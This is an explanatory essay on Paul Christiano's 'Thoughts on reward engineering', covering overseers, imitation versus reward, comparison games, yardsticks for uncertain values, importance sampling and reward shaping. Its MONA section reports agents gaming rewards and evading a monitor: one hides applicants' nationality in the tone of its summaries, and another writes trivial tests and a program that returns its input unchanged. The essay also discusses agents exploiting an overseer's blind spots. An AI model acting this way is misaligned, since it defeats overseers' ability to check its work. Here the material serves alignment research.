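# Paul Christiano's "Thoughts on reward engineering"

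## The question, the overseer and the choice of reward over imitation

"Thoughts on reward engineering" is an essay by Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment, the field concerned with making AI systems do what people intend. It discusses how to turn a person's preferences into a number that a learning algorithm can increase, which is one step in training such systems. Christiano wrote the essay in about 2016 (the exact date of first publication is uncertain) and republished it in January 2019 on the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research.

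The training method is reinforcement learning. An agent, the system being trained, takes an action and receives a number called the reward. The algorithm then adjusts the agent so that actions like the well-rewarded ones become more likely, and the cycle repeats many times. For a board game, the reward is easy to write down: 1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss. Nobody can write a rule like that for "give me good advice about my career", so somebody has to judge what the agent proposes. Christiano calls that judge the overseer, and pictures either the user or, more realistically, a team of engineers and researchers acting on the user's behalf. The reward function R(a) is the number the overseer gives to an action a.

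The question is which R(a) the overseer should choose, given that training will push the agent hard towards whatever scores well. In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), Jan Leike and colleagues describe the larger aim as creating agents that behave as their users intend. The reward is only a means to that aim, and a capable agent may find actions that score well but that the user would hate.

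Christiano simplifies the setting in two ways. First, the agent takes a single action instead of a sequence. Every difficulty in this one-shot case also arises in the sequential case, which has further complications. Second, the overseer computes R(a) case by case, looking at the particular action, whereas programmers normally write a fast function in advance that can score any action. Judging one action is strictly easier than writing such a function, but it is slow, so Christiano hopes to use semi-supervised reinforcement learning, where the overseer computes the true reward for only some episodes.

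Within that setting, he works through six problems: consequences far in the future, inconsistent and noisy human judgement, the agent's uncertainty about what the overseer values, stakes that differ hugely between decisions, tasks where almost every action is worthless, and rewards too complicated to compute quickly. He regards these as relatively straightforward for whoever designs the reward, though the learning tasks may still be very hard. An appendix names three harder problems. Informed oversight means knowing what the agent knows about its own action, capability amplification means getting better reasoning than the overseer starts with, and reward hacking means the agent scores well through a flaw in the evaluation.

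### Where the essay comes from

The term "reward engineering" comes from Daniel Dewey, who argued in 2014 that as reinforcement learning systems become more general and autonomous, designing rewards that bring out the desired behaviour becomes more important and more difficult. Christiano borrowed the term, at first loosely, for research that replaces a hard-to-optimise objective with a more convenient proxy that a machine learning system supplies.

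Christiano defined reward engineering more precisely in a companion post, "The reward engineering problem" (2016). An agent interacts with an environment and leaves a transcript of what it did. An evaluation turns the transcript into a reward between 0 and 1. The problem is to find an evaluation such that, if the agent learns to get a high reward, we will be happy with how it behaves. In his Alignment Forum sequence *Iterated Amplification*, Christiano (2018) placed this post in the part on what still needs doing. "Thoughts on reward engineering" opens the next part, on possible approaches.

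The companion post also assumes unlimited access to an overseer who is smarter than the agent and makes good decisions. Newcomers tend to find this odd, because worries about AI usually involve a weak human trying to supervise a strong machine. Rohin Shah explained in the Alignment Newsletter's *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality* that the overseer need not be an unaided human. People can use AI tools to produce the reward, and the combined team may be smarter than the agent in training. Christiano hopes for such an overseer, but the essay on its own does not show how to get one. He concedes that with an unaided person as overseer, the trained agent's understanding of distant consequences and of what is worth wanting would never rise above the human level.

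### Amplification, distillation and the place of the reward

The smarter overseer is supposed to come from a loop with two alternating steps.

Amplification uses the current agent to build a more capable but slower system. A person with a hard question splits it into smaller ones, gives each to a copy of the agent, and combines the answers. For example, if the question is whether a proposed drug trial is well designed, one copy can check the sample size, another can look for earlier trials, and a third can list the ways patients might drop out. The person then weighs their findings. The group may be able to judge the trial even though no single copy could.

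Distillation uses training to turn that slow group back into a fast agent. Each new agent serves as the assistant in the next round of amplification. If every round works, the overseer and the agent both improve, and the overseer stays more capable than the agent.

Distillation is where a training signal has to come from somewhere, and there are two candidates. William_S (2019), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, tried to write both down, and with a correction that Shah made in the comments they look like this:

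- **Imitation.** Put a question Y to the amplified overseer, record its answer X*, and do this for many questions. Then adjust the agent to make X* more probable whenever it meets Y.
- **Reward.** Let the agent produce its own answer X. Ask the amplified overseer how good X is as an answer to Y, and call the reply R(X). Then adjust the agent's parameters in the direction R(X) · ∇ log p(X), where p(X) is the probability the agent gave to X.

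The gradient ∇ log p(X) is the direction of parameter change that raises the log-probability of X fastest, and the reward scales the size of the step. An answer with reward 0.9 gets three times the weight of an answer with reward 0.3. Since probabilities must sum to one, good answers become more likely and bad ones less likely over many samples. In practice, we subtract a baseline from the reward, such as the average reward. If that average is 0.5, the update for the answer with reward 0.3 makes that answer less likely.

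Shah was puzzled that anyone would call this reinforcement learning, which normally involves working out which of many past moves deserves credit for a later result, whereas here the overseer scores a single answer once. Christiano replied that the agent still has to output its answer one word at a time, so the usual algorithms apply. On Shah's reading of that reply, each added word is a move with no reward, and the move that ends the answer receives the overseer's score for the whole answer. This also suggests why the single-action simplification is less restrictive than it sounds, since an entire essay or computer program can count as one action a.

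Shah concluded that iterated amplification needs a solution to reward engineering as long as distillation works by optimisation, since an optimiser needs something to optimise, but that a different kind of AI or safety scheme might not need one.

### Three routes from an overseer to a training signal

Suppose the smarter overseer exists. The companion post considers three ways to use it.

In direct supervision, the overseer looks at what the agent did and scores it. This works if the overseer knows more than the agent about what is good, because the agent's best guess at the score is then also its best guess at the action's true quality. But the agent is especially well informed about how it arrived at its action, which creates the problem of informed oversight. For example, an agent that has copied a picture can pass it off as original.

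In imitation learning, the overseer performs the task instead of scoring the agent, and the agent learns to produce similar behaviour. Christiano objects to this with an example about block towers. The demonstrator stacks blocks quickly, and the tower stands 99% of the time and falls 1% of the time. The agent is clumsier, and its tower falls whenever it stacks quickly. It could probably build a good tower by going slowly, but the demonstrator never goes slowly, so the agent has no slow building to copy.

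Imitation can move the agent towards failure. One way to train an imitator is to train a second model, a discriminator, to tell the agent's transcripts from the demonstrator's, and to reward the agent for fooling it. The best possible discriminator rates a transcript by the chance that it came from the demonstrator. If it sees equal numbers from each, that chance is p_H/(p_H + p_A), where p_H and p_A are how often the demonstrator and the agent produce that kind of transcript. Suppose the demonstrator produces a fast build that collapses 1% of the time and never produces a slow build that stands, while the agent currently does each half the time. The agent's fast collapse gets 0.01/(0.01 + 0.5), or about 0.02, and its slow success gets 0/(0 + 0.5) = 0, so training moves it towards the fast collapse. An overseer who scored towers 1 for standing and 0 for fallen would move the agent towards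 building slowly.

One could ask the demonstrator to slow down, but Christiano worries that finding a version of a task that a weaker agent can manage may be much harder than doing the task, because it requires a detailed understanding of what the agent can and can't do. He proposes "meeting halfway", in which the discriminator's output helps the demonstrator behave more like the agent, but he is not at all sure that it could work.

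The last route is inverse reinforcement learning, which uses the overseer's behaviour to infer the reward function they seem to be maximising, then trains the agent on it. For block towers this looks better than copying, because an agent that has inferred "standing towers are good" can pursue that goal at its own pace. But a demonstrator who always builds a perfect tower gives no evidence about trade-offs between imperfect ones, such as whether to choose height or stability when the agent can't achieve both. Asking the overseer would help, but the algorithm would then need to model how the overseer's statements relate to their goals, which is much more complex than fitting behaviour.

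Solving that difficulty completely would still leave a worse one. The ordinary way to use an inferred reward function is to give it a transcript and get back a score, which is also how a direct supervisor works. If the transcript of a copied picture looks the same as the transcript of an original one, the inferred function gives both the same score, just as a human judge would. Inverse reinforcement learning therefore replaces the human judge without supplying the information the judge lacked. Christiano saw a possible escape in reward functions defined over whole possible worlds instead of transcripts, but these seem to require agents that plan with an explicit model of the world, and such agents may not be the most effective.

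Shah thought direct supervision was the most likely way forward, provided that semi-supervised techniques reduce its cost and other work makes it robust. Christiano's essay also relies on direct supervision, and all six problems it discusses are about making the supervisor's scores usable.

### Why not just imitate the amplified overseer?

The block-tower argument assumes that the agent can't match the demonstrator. This is less obviously true in iterated amplification, as a reader argued in the 2019 comments on the essay. The reader observed that people usually choose reinforcement learning because they have no demonstrator, because evaluating is easier than demonstrating, or because they want to exceed the demonstrator. None of these reasons seems to apply when an amplified overseer can already perform at the level the trained agent is meant to reach, so it is unclear what the reward adds.

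Christiano answered that if reinforcement learning produces more capable systems, other developers will use it, and a safe method that gives it up will not be competitive. He could not see how purely supervised training would keep pace unless reinforcement learning turns out to add nothing, in which case there is nothing to worry about. Even a tenfold slowdown from a resource-intensive overseer might be a small loss compared with giving up reinforcement learning. He has also worried about what happens once amplification takes the overseer beyond the capacity of the model being trained. As in the block tower example, the agent may be unable to copy a demonstrator even when one exists, which weakens the commenter's premise.

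Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher in the discussion, was more sceptical about leaving the supervised setting. He preferred to have the agent learn its answers by imitating the amplified overseer, while the overseer separately inspects the agent's internals to verify that it is transparent and doing the right thing. He replied that the competitiveness of this approach would depend on how capable the ideal amplified human is and how much overhead the inspection adds. He accepted that the same inspection could accompany training on a reward.

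Wei Dai raised the safety case for imitation in a comment on William_S's post, and the update rule above illustrates it. If the amplified overseer has any blind spot, an agent trained on reward for long enough will sample an answer that exploits it. That answer gets a high score, the update makes it more probable, and eventually the agent gives it routinely, even if nobody intended an attack. An imitator has no direct incentive to stray from what the overseer would have answered, and if the overseer searches only cautiously among possible answers, a good imitator will be cautious too.

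William_S replied that imitation has the same problem. An overseer giving demonstrations could search over every possible answer and return the one that looks best, and an agent that imitates this overseer would copy the flawed answers. One could tell the overseer to search less, but nobody had worked out what a safe limited search is, or whether the system would stay capable with one. This seems right, and it means that the choice of training signal matters less than how hard any part of the system optimises against the overseer's judgement. *Solving hard scientific problems usually requires compelling insights* similarly describes how its author came to find the case for trustworthy imitation less compelling after deciding that the line between imitation and reinforcement learning is blurrier than it had seemed.

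William_S favoured combining imitation and reward. The agent should learn faster from imitation when human data gives it a good start, because it doesn't have to find good answers by exploring. It should do better with reward when that start is poor or the demonstration is hard to reproduce exactly.

Language model developers now routinely combine imitation and reinforcement learning. The Chinese company DeepSeek published an unusually direct comparison of the two in its 2025 report on the R1 models. It first trained a large model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning without any demonstrations of reasoning, using simple rules to check its answers. The model's score on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Its reasoning was hard to read, so DeepSeek trained R1 to imitate a few thousand worked examples before applying reinforcement learning. It then trained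 smaller models to imitate about 800,000 examples, most of them generated with the large model's help. A model with 32 billion parameters trained this way scored 72.6% on the AIME, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size trained by large-scale reinforcement learning.

These results partly support both sides of the 2019 argument. Imitation worked much better when a stronger demonstrator was available, much as the commenter expected. But the demonstrator owed its strength to reinforcement learning, as Christiano would have predicted, and DeepSeek found that more reinforcement learning after imitation improved the small models further. The comparison doesn't address Wei Dai's worry, because a rule that checks a mathematical answer is far harder to fool than an overseer judging whether advice is good.

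## What the reward measures: predictions, comparisons and a common unit

Direct supervision requires the overseer to give each action a numerical reward. The first three of Christiano's six problems concern what that reward should measure.

### Consequences that arrive too late

Christiano imagines a user who cares only about human happiness, and who therefore wants the agent to help advance basic science that may one day improve cancer treatment. If the reward were human happiness itself, reinforcement learning could discover that science helps only by seeing the results, and one trial of a forty-year plan takes forty years. Running a million trials in parallel wouldn't help, because the first correction to the agent's behaviour would still come in year forty. Algorithms that pass credit from a late reward back to an early action have the same limit, since the late reward has to arrive first.

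Christiano sees only one real approach, which is to base the reward on a forecast. The overseer judges what the action will probably lead to and how good that would be. If a research project has a 5% chance of producing a treatment that the overseer values at 1,000, and otherwise produces nothing, its reward today is 50.

Before computing R(a), the overseer can carry out the action and use the short-term consequences, such as the project's first laboratory results, to inform its forecast. Christiano argues that any data the training process could have used can go to the overseer as an input instead.

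The drawback is that the overseer's judgment limits the agent's competence. If the overseer overrates a fashionable line of research, the agent gets more reward for proposing it than for proposing one that would work, even if the agent could tell the difference. Christiano hopes that capability amplification will raise this limit by improving the overseer.

### Myopic training with a far-sighted overseer

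Researchers at Google DeepMind later built a training method on a similar idea, for a different reason. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, wanted to prevent reward hacks that take several steps, where an early action sets up a later reward that the agent hasn't earned. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning chooses each action to maximise its own reward plus all the rewards that follow. MONA chooses it to maximise

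r_I + r_A,

where r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Later rewards never flow back to earlier actions, so training gives the agent no credit for setting up a hack unless the setup itself looks good to the overseer. In a blog post also titled *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah call the two sources of planning foresight via optimization and foresight via reward. MONA keeps only the second.

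In their loan experiment, a language model (Gemini 1.5 Flash) summarised a loan application, then used only that summary to decide whether to accept it. The researchers built the data so that the applicant's cash flow predicted the correct decision 70% of the time and nationality predicted it 100% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent scored almost perfectly without triggering the monitor, which should have required using nationality. It had learned to describe applicants of some nationalities in a gloomier tone and to use that tone when deciding. When the researchers swapped the nationality on otherwise identical applications, its performance collapsed. With the same rewards, the MONA agent decided correctly about 70% of the time, and swapping nationalities made no difference.

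A second experiment asked the model to write ten tests for a programming problem and then a program that passed them. The reward for the tests measured whether they were correct, but not whether they were thorough. After about 500 training steps, when asked for a program to sort a list, the ordinary agent wrote the same test ten times, using a list already in order, and a program that returned its input unchanged. The MONA agent's program called Python's sorting function. The MONA agent earned less of the reward measured during training, but did better on tests the researchers had held back.

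The third was a toy grid in which the agent was meant to push one box into a hole but could score twice by blocking a camera. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, used data released by the DeepMind team. Ordinary training ended with 91.5% reward hacking and 7.7% intended behaviour, while MONA ended with 0.0% reward hacking and 99.9% intended behaviour.

Those MONA runs used a perfect overseer, whose approval came from a policy that already solved the task properly. Heath replaced it with simple learned classifiers. Heath's best run showed no hacking, but only 11.9% intended behaviour. This is weak evidence either way, because Heath trained for at most 3,072 steps, compared with about a million in the original, and an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to hack.

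MONA makes the competence cap more precise. Suppose r_A is the value an expert would achieve by taking over after the agent's action. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent which maximises r_I + r_A in every state does at least as well as that expert, because the expert's own choice is always among the options. A chess player who can judge positions but often overlooks good moves could therefore train an agent that plays better than they do. But the agent can't learn a move this way if the overseer fails to see its merit. The DeepMind team's example is move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, which looked like a blunder to top players and turned out to be brilliant. The team accepts this limitation and does not recommend MONA for current systems. MONA also doesn't prevent single-step hacks, such as a program that checks for each test case and prints the expected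 answer.

One result from Farquhar and colleagues is in tension with Christiano's advice to observe before scoring. In a variant of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model read each summary and made the decision, and the decision's outcome served as the approval. The agent was still myopic, yet it learned to pass nationality to the frozen model through the tone of the summary. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on what happens when somebody carries it out. A better forecaster can also bring the problem back. If the overseer asks a prediction market, traders may notice the hidden signal and correctly predict a high score, causing the overseer to reward a signal it never noticed.

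The conflict is smaller if "short-term" means very short. A commenter on the blog post suggested that an overseer of a computer-using agent should see the immediate result of each click, which seems safe and prevents silly mistakes. The danger grows when the observation window is long enough for the agent to arrange what the overseer will see. Christiano is right that the overseer can use the information in any training data, but it doesn't follow that every input is safe.

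### Comparing instead of scoring

Even a good forecaster struggles to compare two actions with nearly equal effects. Christiano's example is an overseer estimating how a cup of coffee will affect Alice's happiness in a year. Suppose the true effect is 1 point, and the overseer estimates her happiness at about 700 both with and without the coffee, each with a standard error of 20. If the errors are independent, the difference has a standard error of √(20² + 20²), or about 28. An overseer who subtracts one estimate from the other gets the sign right about 51% of the time. Averaging about 3,200 independent repetitions would reduce the standard error to half the size of the effect.

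Most of that error concerns things the coffee doesn't affect, such as whether Alice will like her job next year. An overseer who estimates only the coffee's effect can ignore them. If the two estimates share 99.9% of their error variance, the shared part cancels and the error of the difference falls to about 0.9.

Christiano therefore replaces the absolute score with a comparison function C(a, a′), which measures how much better a is than a′ and satisfies C(a, a′) = −C(a′, a). He hopes that people's errors in these comparisons will depend on the size of the difference between the actions, not on how good each one is. This doesn't cover every kind of error, since an overseer who always favours longer answers will also favour them when comparing two answers directly.

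Comparison also complicates the advice to look at short-term consequences first. Alice can't both drink the coffee and not drink it, so the overseer has to compare a morning it observed with one it imagines. Christiano expects this to add noise, but of a kind that reinforcement learning already has to handle.

Training on comparisons requires a second action to compare each action with. Christiano sets up a zero-sum game in which two agents propose actions a and a′ and receive rewards C(a, a′) and C(a′, a). If the overseer's preferences are consistent, so that C(a, a′) is the difference between the two actions' underlying scores, both agents should propose the highest-scoring action, so the game is useful only when preferences are inconsistent.

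Suppose the overseer prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x, each by 1 point. No action is best. Let an agent play them with probabilities p_x, p_y and p_z. An opponent's expected reward against this mixture is:

- p_y − p_z for playing x,
- p_z − p_x for playing y,
- p_x − p_y for playing z.

At equilibrium none of these can be positive, or the opponent would switch to that action. They sum to zero, so all three are zero, and each action has probability one third. With unequal margins, each action's probability is proportional to the margin between the other two. If x beats y by 4 points and the other margins stay at 1, the agent plays x and y each one sixth of the time and z two thirds of the time.

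The equilibrium guarantees that no alternative beats the agent's mixture on average. It also rules out any action that does worse than some other action against every possible opponent. This is roughly the protection Christiano claims, though it covers only options the agent could think of.

It does not guarantee that the overseer will be happy with the action they actually get. In the cycle above, whichever action the agent draws, the overseer would have preferred another. It also doesn't guarantee that any of the options is good, or that training will reach the equilibrium. For example, two agents that each keep switching to the best reply to the other will go around the cycle forever.

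### Language models trained on the game

The best-known way to train on human comparisons, which Christiano and colleagues tested in 2017, fits a single score to each option and then maximises it. A single score can't represent a cycle of preferences. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, dropped the score and trained language models on what is in effect Christiano's game. They fit a model of P(y ≻ y′), which can be read as the probability that a randomly chosen person prefers answer y to answer y′, and look for the policy that no other policy beats. Subtracting one half from P gives an antisymmetric comparison function. But P measures what share of people prefer y, not how much better y is, so a tiny improvement that everybody notices scores higher (1) than a life-saving one that only 60% of people recognise (0.6).

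Preference cycles can come from disagreement between people as well as from inconsistent individuals. Munos and colleagues describe three types of people choosing among three answers. The first type prefers the second answer to the first, the second prefers the first to the third, and the third prefers the third to the second. Each type is otherwise indifferent. If the types make up 30%, 35% and 35% of the population, a model trained to maximise a single score always gives the first answer. If the shares are 36%, 32% and 32%, it always gives the second. The equilibrium probabilities of the three answers change only from 35%, 35% and 30% to 32%, 32% and 36%. Munos and colleagues argue that the equilibrium therefore represents a divided population better. That seems reasonable for matters of taste, but if one of the answers is factually wrong, giving it about a third of the time is not an advantage.

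There is some evidence that learned preferences are inconsistent in this way. *Extragradient Preference Optimization (EGPO)* (2025) used a small language model as the judge and found that one training method did worse than Munos and colleagues' algorithm against a common reference model, but consistently beat that algorithm head to head. Ranking the two methods by their results against the reference model would have put them in the wrong order.

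In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) re-implemented one of the practical methods, Direct Nash Optimization. In each round, the current model writes several answers to a prompt, and GPT-4o adds its own answer and rates them all. The method keeps pairs whose ratings differ widely and trains the model to favour the higher-rated answer in each pair. The researchers then measured how often a judge preferred the model's answers to GPT-4o's, correcting for length. Three rounds raised this win rate from 31.7% to 45.3% for Llama 3.1 8B and from 6.8% to 18.4% for Mistral 7B.

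These are large gains, but I would not credit them to the game. GPT-4o was the teacher, the rater and the final judge, and judges tend to favour models trained on the judge's own output. Removing GPT-4o's answers from training was one of several changes that each lowered the score by 6 to 10 points. The theory guarantees convergence for the average of the policies from all rounds, assuming exact updates, whereas the practical method keeps one model and approximates each update. It also rates answers one at a time, which brings back the absolute scores that comparisons were supposed to replace, and a single set of ratings can't contain a cycle of preferences.

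Results with other methods suggest the same conclusion. Tsai and colleagues cite 44.7% on the standard version of the benchmark for SimPO, which assumes a single score per answer, and 42.6% for INPO, which uses the game with a true pairwise preference model. The two started from different versions of Llama 3 8B, so this isn't a clean comparison, but it gives no sign that the game helps much on ordinary chat prompts. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) extends the game approach to image generators and describes a version with more than two players.

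### A unit for uncertain values

Even if the comparisons are accurate, the agent is still uncertain about exactly what the overseer values, so it has to take several possibilities into account when it acts. To average over them, it needs a common unit, which Christiano calls a yardstick. His example is one dollar in the user's bank account.

Christiano measures the value of replacing a with a′ by asking what chance of the swap is worth one dollar. If a 1/n chance is worth a dollar, the swap is worth n dollars. For example, a user who would pay a dollar for a 1-in-500 chance of swapping one job offer for another values the swap at 500 dollars. This is more precise than asking how many dollars would make up for getting a′ instead of a, because the thousandth dollar is usually worth less to the user than the first. Christiano's question involves only one dollar, so diminishing returns don't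 distort the answer.

Economists build utility functions for a single person in the same way, and the choice of unit doesn't affect that person's decisions. Measuring in cents instead of dollars just multiplies every number by 100. But when we average over several possible versions of the overseer, the choice of unit can change the decision, because a dollar may be worth different amounts to different versions.

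In an example with two actions, a and b, and two possible overseers, both overseers value an hour of the user's time at 1 unit but value a dollar differently.

| | Version 1 (90% likely) | Version 2 (10% likely) | Average lead of a |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value of a dollar | 1 unit | 0.01 units | |
| Lead of a over b | 10 units | −1 unit | |
| Lead in dollars | 10 | −100 | 9 − 10 = −1 |
| Lead in hours | 10 | −1 | 9 − 0.1 = 8.9 |

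The agent picks b if it counts in dollars and a if it counts in hours, even though the actions and probabilities are the same. In general, a version with probability p that values the yardstick at v gets weight p/v. In dollars, the unlikely version gets weight 0.1/0.01 = 10, while the likely one gets 0.9. The weight grows without limit as v approaches zero.

Shah (2019), in *Alignment Newsletter #43*, objected that the proposal gives too much influence to reward functions that place a low value on the yardstick and a high value on other things. Christiano had anticipated this problem, noting that if the overseer might decide that dollars are worthless, the agent would care mostly about the worlds where that happens. He advises choosing a yardstick whose value stays fairly stable across the possibilities, such as a basket containing a minute of the user's time, 0.1% of the day's income and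 other goods. He suspects that no exact basket will work as well as an overseer who uses common sense to judge each decision's importance relative to an idealised amount of influence in the world. He would also like the yardstick to be simple, and ideally the same throughout a project.

A basket does help in the case above. One dollar plus one hour is worth 2 units to the first version and 1.01 to the second, so *a* leads by 4.5 − 0.1 = 4.4 baskets. The weights can become extremely large only if a version of the overseer places almost no value on anything in the basket. But this doesn't fully answer Shah, because to know that a basket is stable, we need to compare its value across versions of the overseer, and the yardstick was supposed to provide that comparison. The difficulty isn't visible in the table because the table assumes "units" that both versions share.

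A similar difficulty arises in the two-envelopes problem. One envelope holds twice as much money as the other, and you pick one at random. Call its contents 1. The other holds either 2 or 0.5, which averages 1.25, so it seems you should switch. But after switching, you could use the same reasoning to justify switching back. The mistake is to treat the contents of your envelope as a fixed unit when you don't know how much it holds. Similarly, in the table, an hour is worth 10.9 dollars on average, but a dollar is worth 0.9 hours on average. Counting actual money resolves the envelope problem, but there may be no equivalent unit for comparing two versions of a person's values.

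William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord address this problem in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), for rival moral theories rather than possible overseers. They recommend choosing the option with the highest expected value when theories share a scale. When each theory has its own scale and nothing connects them, they propose rescaling the theories so that their values have the same variance. If we do this over just a and b, each version's preferred action leads by the same amount, so the agent follows the 90% version and picks a, without needing a yardstick. But with only two options, a version that cares desperately about the choice then counts no more than one that barely cares, which loses information the yardstick was meant to capture.

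Christiano hopes that a wide range of yardsticks will lead to sensible behaviour, and he doesn't claim that any one of them is correct. If they disagree sharply, he takes that as a warning to think carefully about how we are applying reinforcement learning.

The same arithmetic applies when one agent serves many real users. Christiano asks which users' accents a speech system will use its limited capacity to understand. Suppose two people care equally about a correct transcript, but a dollar means ten times as much to the poorer one. If the richer user would pay $5 for the transcript, the poorer one would pay 50 cents, so an agent that measures value in dollars gives the richer user's accent ten times as much weight. Measuring value in minutes of each person's time would give different weights. Christiano finds economic reasoning useful for such choices, but acknowledges other reasonable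 perspectives.

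## Training on the reward: unequal stakes, hints and costly evaluation

The last three of Christiano's six problems can make even an accurate reward in a sensible unit hard to learn from. Some decisions matter far more than others, some tasks give almost every action the same terrible reward, and some rewards take too long to compute. In the last two cases, where rewards are sparse or complex, Christiano wants to give the agent as much help as possible without changing the definition of the task, so he advises against swapping the reward for an easier one.

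### When a few decisions matter most

Suppose an assistant makes small decisions, where the right choice earns 1¢, and large ones, where it earns $10,000. If both kinds are equally common, the small decisions hardly matter. Training will neglect them automatically, because once we scale all the rewards down so that the large rewards don't damage the model, the small rewards are too tiny to have any effect.

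Suppose there are a million small decisions for every large one. Each kind is worth $10,000 in total, so the agent should learn both. But 100,000 randomly chosen training episodes have only about a 10% chance of including a large decision, and if one does appear, its reward is a million times the usual size.

Christiano recommends importance sampling, which means showing the agent the high-stakes cases more often than they naturally occur and shrinking their rewards to compensate. If a kind of case makes up a share p of real decisions and a share q of training episodes, we multiply its reward by p/q. Its contribution to the average stays the same, because q × (p/q) × R = p × R. If each kind fills half of the training episodes, the numbers are:

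| | Real share p | Training share q | Weight p/q | Reward | Weighted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small decisions | 0.999999 | 0.5 | about 2 | 1¢ | about 2¢ |
| Large decisions | 0.000001 | 0.5 | about 0.000002 | $10,000 | about 2¢ |

All the rewards are now about the same size, so an ordinary algorithm can handle them. Christiano thinks it is quite natural for several scales to matter equally in total, for example when decisions with ten times the stakes are a tenth as common.

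Some current algorithms discard the stakes. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo et al., 2026) trains language models with GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each prompt, subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the group's standard deviation. After that division, a prompt whose answers differ by 1¢ produces updates as large as one whose answers differ by $10,000. We can then express a prompt's importance only through how often it appears, so we would oversample the large decisions and leave out the weights.

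Shah objected that it seems hard to oversample high-stakes decisions without knowing in advance what they are. In the example, if we wrongly class the $10,000 decision as a small one, it gets the small decisions' weight of 2, so its weighted reward is $20,000 on the rare occasions when it appears. The average is still correct, but training again includes the huge, rare reward that importance sampling was meant to remove. Shah wondered whether one could respond to a surprisingly large reward by reducing it and sampling that kind of decision more often from then on, but didn't yet see how to make this work. The agent would at least have to survive the first such decision.

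Importance sampling also can't add information that the records lack. If they contain a single $10,000 decision, showing it half a million times teaches the agent only about that one case. Lessons from smaller decisions may carry over, but Christiano doesn't think this solves the whole problem. For very rare, very important decisions, he suggests simulations, which could at least prevent obvious mistakes. He says nobody really knows how to handle these decisions, and he expects some fundamental limits but also large improvements.

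### Hints that leave the task alone

Christiano's example of a task with sparse rewards is writing an email, since almost every possible string of text is nonsense. An agent that picks 20 words at random from a vocabulary of 10,000 is choosing among 10⁸⁰ possible emails. If every email it tries gets a reward of 0, it learns nothing, because the update is the reward multiplied by a gradient.

The usual remedy is reward shaping, which adds extra rewards for promising behaviour, but this can go badly wrong. In a 1998 experiment, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded an agent for cycling towards a goal but didn't punish it for cycling away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point (quoted in Klassen, 2016, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*).

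In Klassen's simple version, the agent loses 1 point for each move and gains 100 for reaching the goal, so it should go straight there. If we add 3 points for every move towards the goal, the agent gains 2 points for a step forward and loses 1 for a step back. It then gains 1 point from each trip forward and back, so if it doesn't discount later rewards, it does best by never reaching the goal.

Christiano would treat the extra reward as a hint. The agent mostly optimises the hint early in training, and training later shifts towards the true reward. The hint can be partial credit, a small reward for minor victories, or an artificially high discount rate that makes the agent focus on the near future.

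Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found a kind of extra reward that can stay in place permanently. We first choose a potential Φ, a function that rates how promising each state is. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, it receives its ordinary reward plus

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, the amount by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay. The theorem says that every policy that is optimal with this addition is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

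To see why, add up the extra rewards over an episode of T steps. The potential of each state along the way appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so everything cancels except the two ends:

γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If we set the potential of every final state to zero, the total is −Φ(s₀), whatever the agent does. Every policy's return from that starting state shifts by the same amount, so their ranking can't change. In the cycling example, a step back now loses the 3 points that the step forward gained, and a round trip loses 2 points, as it did originally.

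Ng and colleagues also proved that, without assumptions about the environment, any other kind of extra reward for transitions can make the best policy worse. But the theorem doesn't guarantee faster learning. Klassen points out that an ideal potential would be the value of each state under the best policy, which would make learning easy but is roughly what the agent was trying to learn.

The theorem implies that the extra reward gives no guidance in Christiano's simplified setting, where the agent takes a single action and the episode ends, because the reward is −Φ(s₀) for every action. It can help only if we divide the action into steps. For example, an agent that writes an email word by word could receive extra reward whenever a word improves the draft's prospects, though these rewards would still add up to the same total for every finished email.

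Fading out a hint has the opposite strengths. Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, studied a method that biases the agent towards any advice a person gives, then gradually reduces the bias to zero. In their experiments, good advice sped up learning, and bad advice didn't stop the agent from eventually finding the best policy. They also found an error in an earlier method that tried to turn arbitrary advice into a potential. After they corrected the error, good advice no longer sped up learning with that method.

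Fading is therefore more flexible, but it only guarantees where learning ends up after the advice is gone. The agent still needs enough time and exploration to discard bad habits. If it has learned to cycle in circles and no longer tries anything else, removing the bonus won't help.

Demonstrations can also serve as hints. Shah compared two systems that learned complex video games, where random play rarely achieves anything. OpenAI Five, which played Dota 2, relied partly on reward shaping. DeepMind's AlphaStar, which played StarCraft II, began by imitating human games and then improved through reinforcement learning. This hint never faded out completely, because the reinforcement learning still encouraged AlphaStar to try human-like behaviour some of the time, which made unusual strategies easier to discover.

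### Paying for the true reward

A reward that reflects everything we care about, including predictions about the distant future, may be very slow to compute. Christiano hopes to optimise it by using proxies that are faster to compute as hints, along with semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the overseer scores only some episodes. The agent can still learn from the unscored episodes how its environment works and which easily computed signals tend to accompany a high reward.

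If an evaluation costs k times as much as running the agent for an episode, and the overseer evaluates a fraction f of episodes, the total cost is 1 + fk times the cost of running the agent alone. An overseer who costs ten times as much as the agent and judges 1% of episodes adds 0.01 × 10, or 10%, to the cost of running the agent. Judging every episode would make training eleven times as expensive as running the agent alone. An overseer who costs a thousand times as much as the agent could judge only one episode in 10,000 for the same 10% increase.

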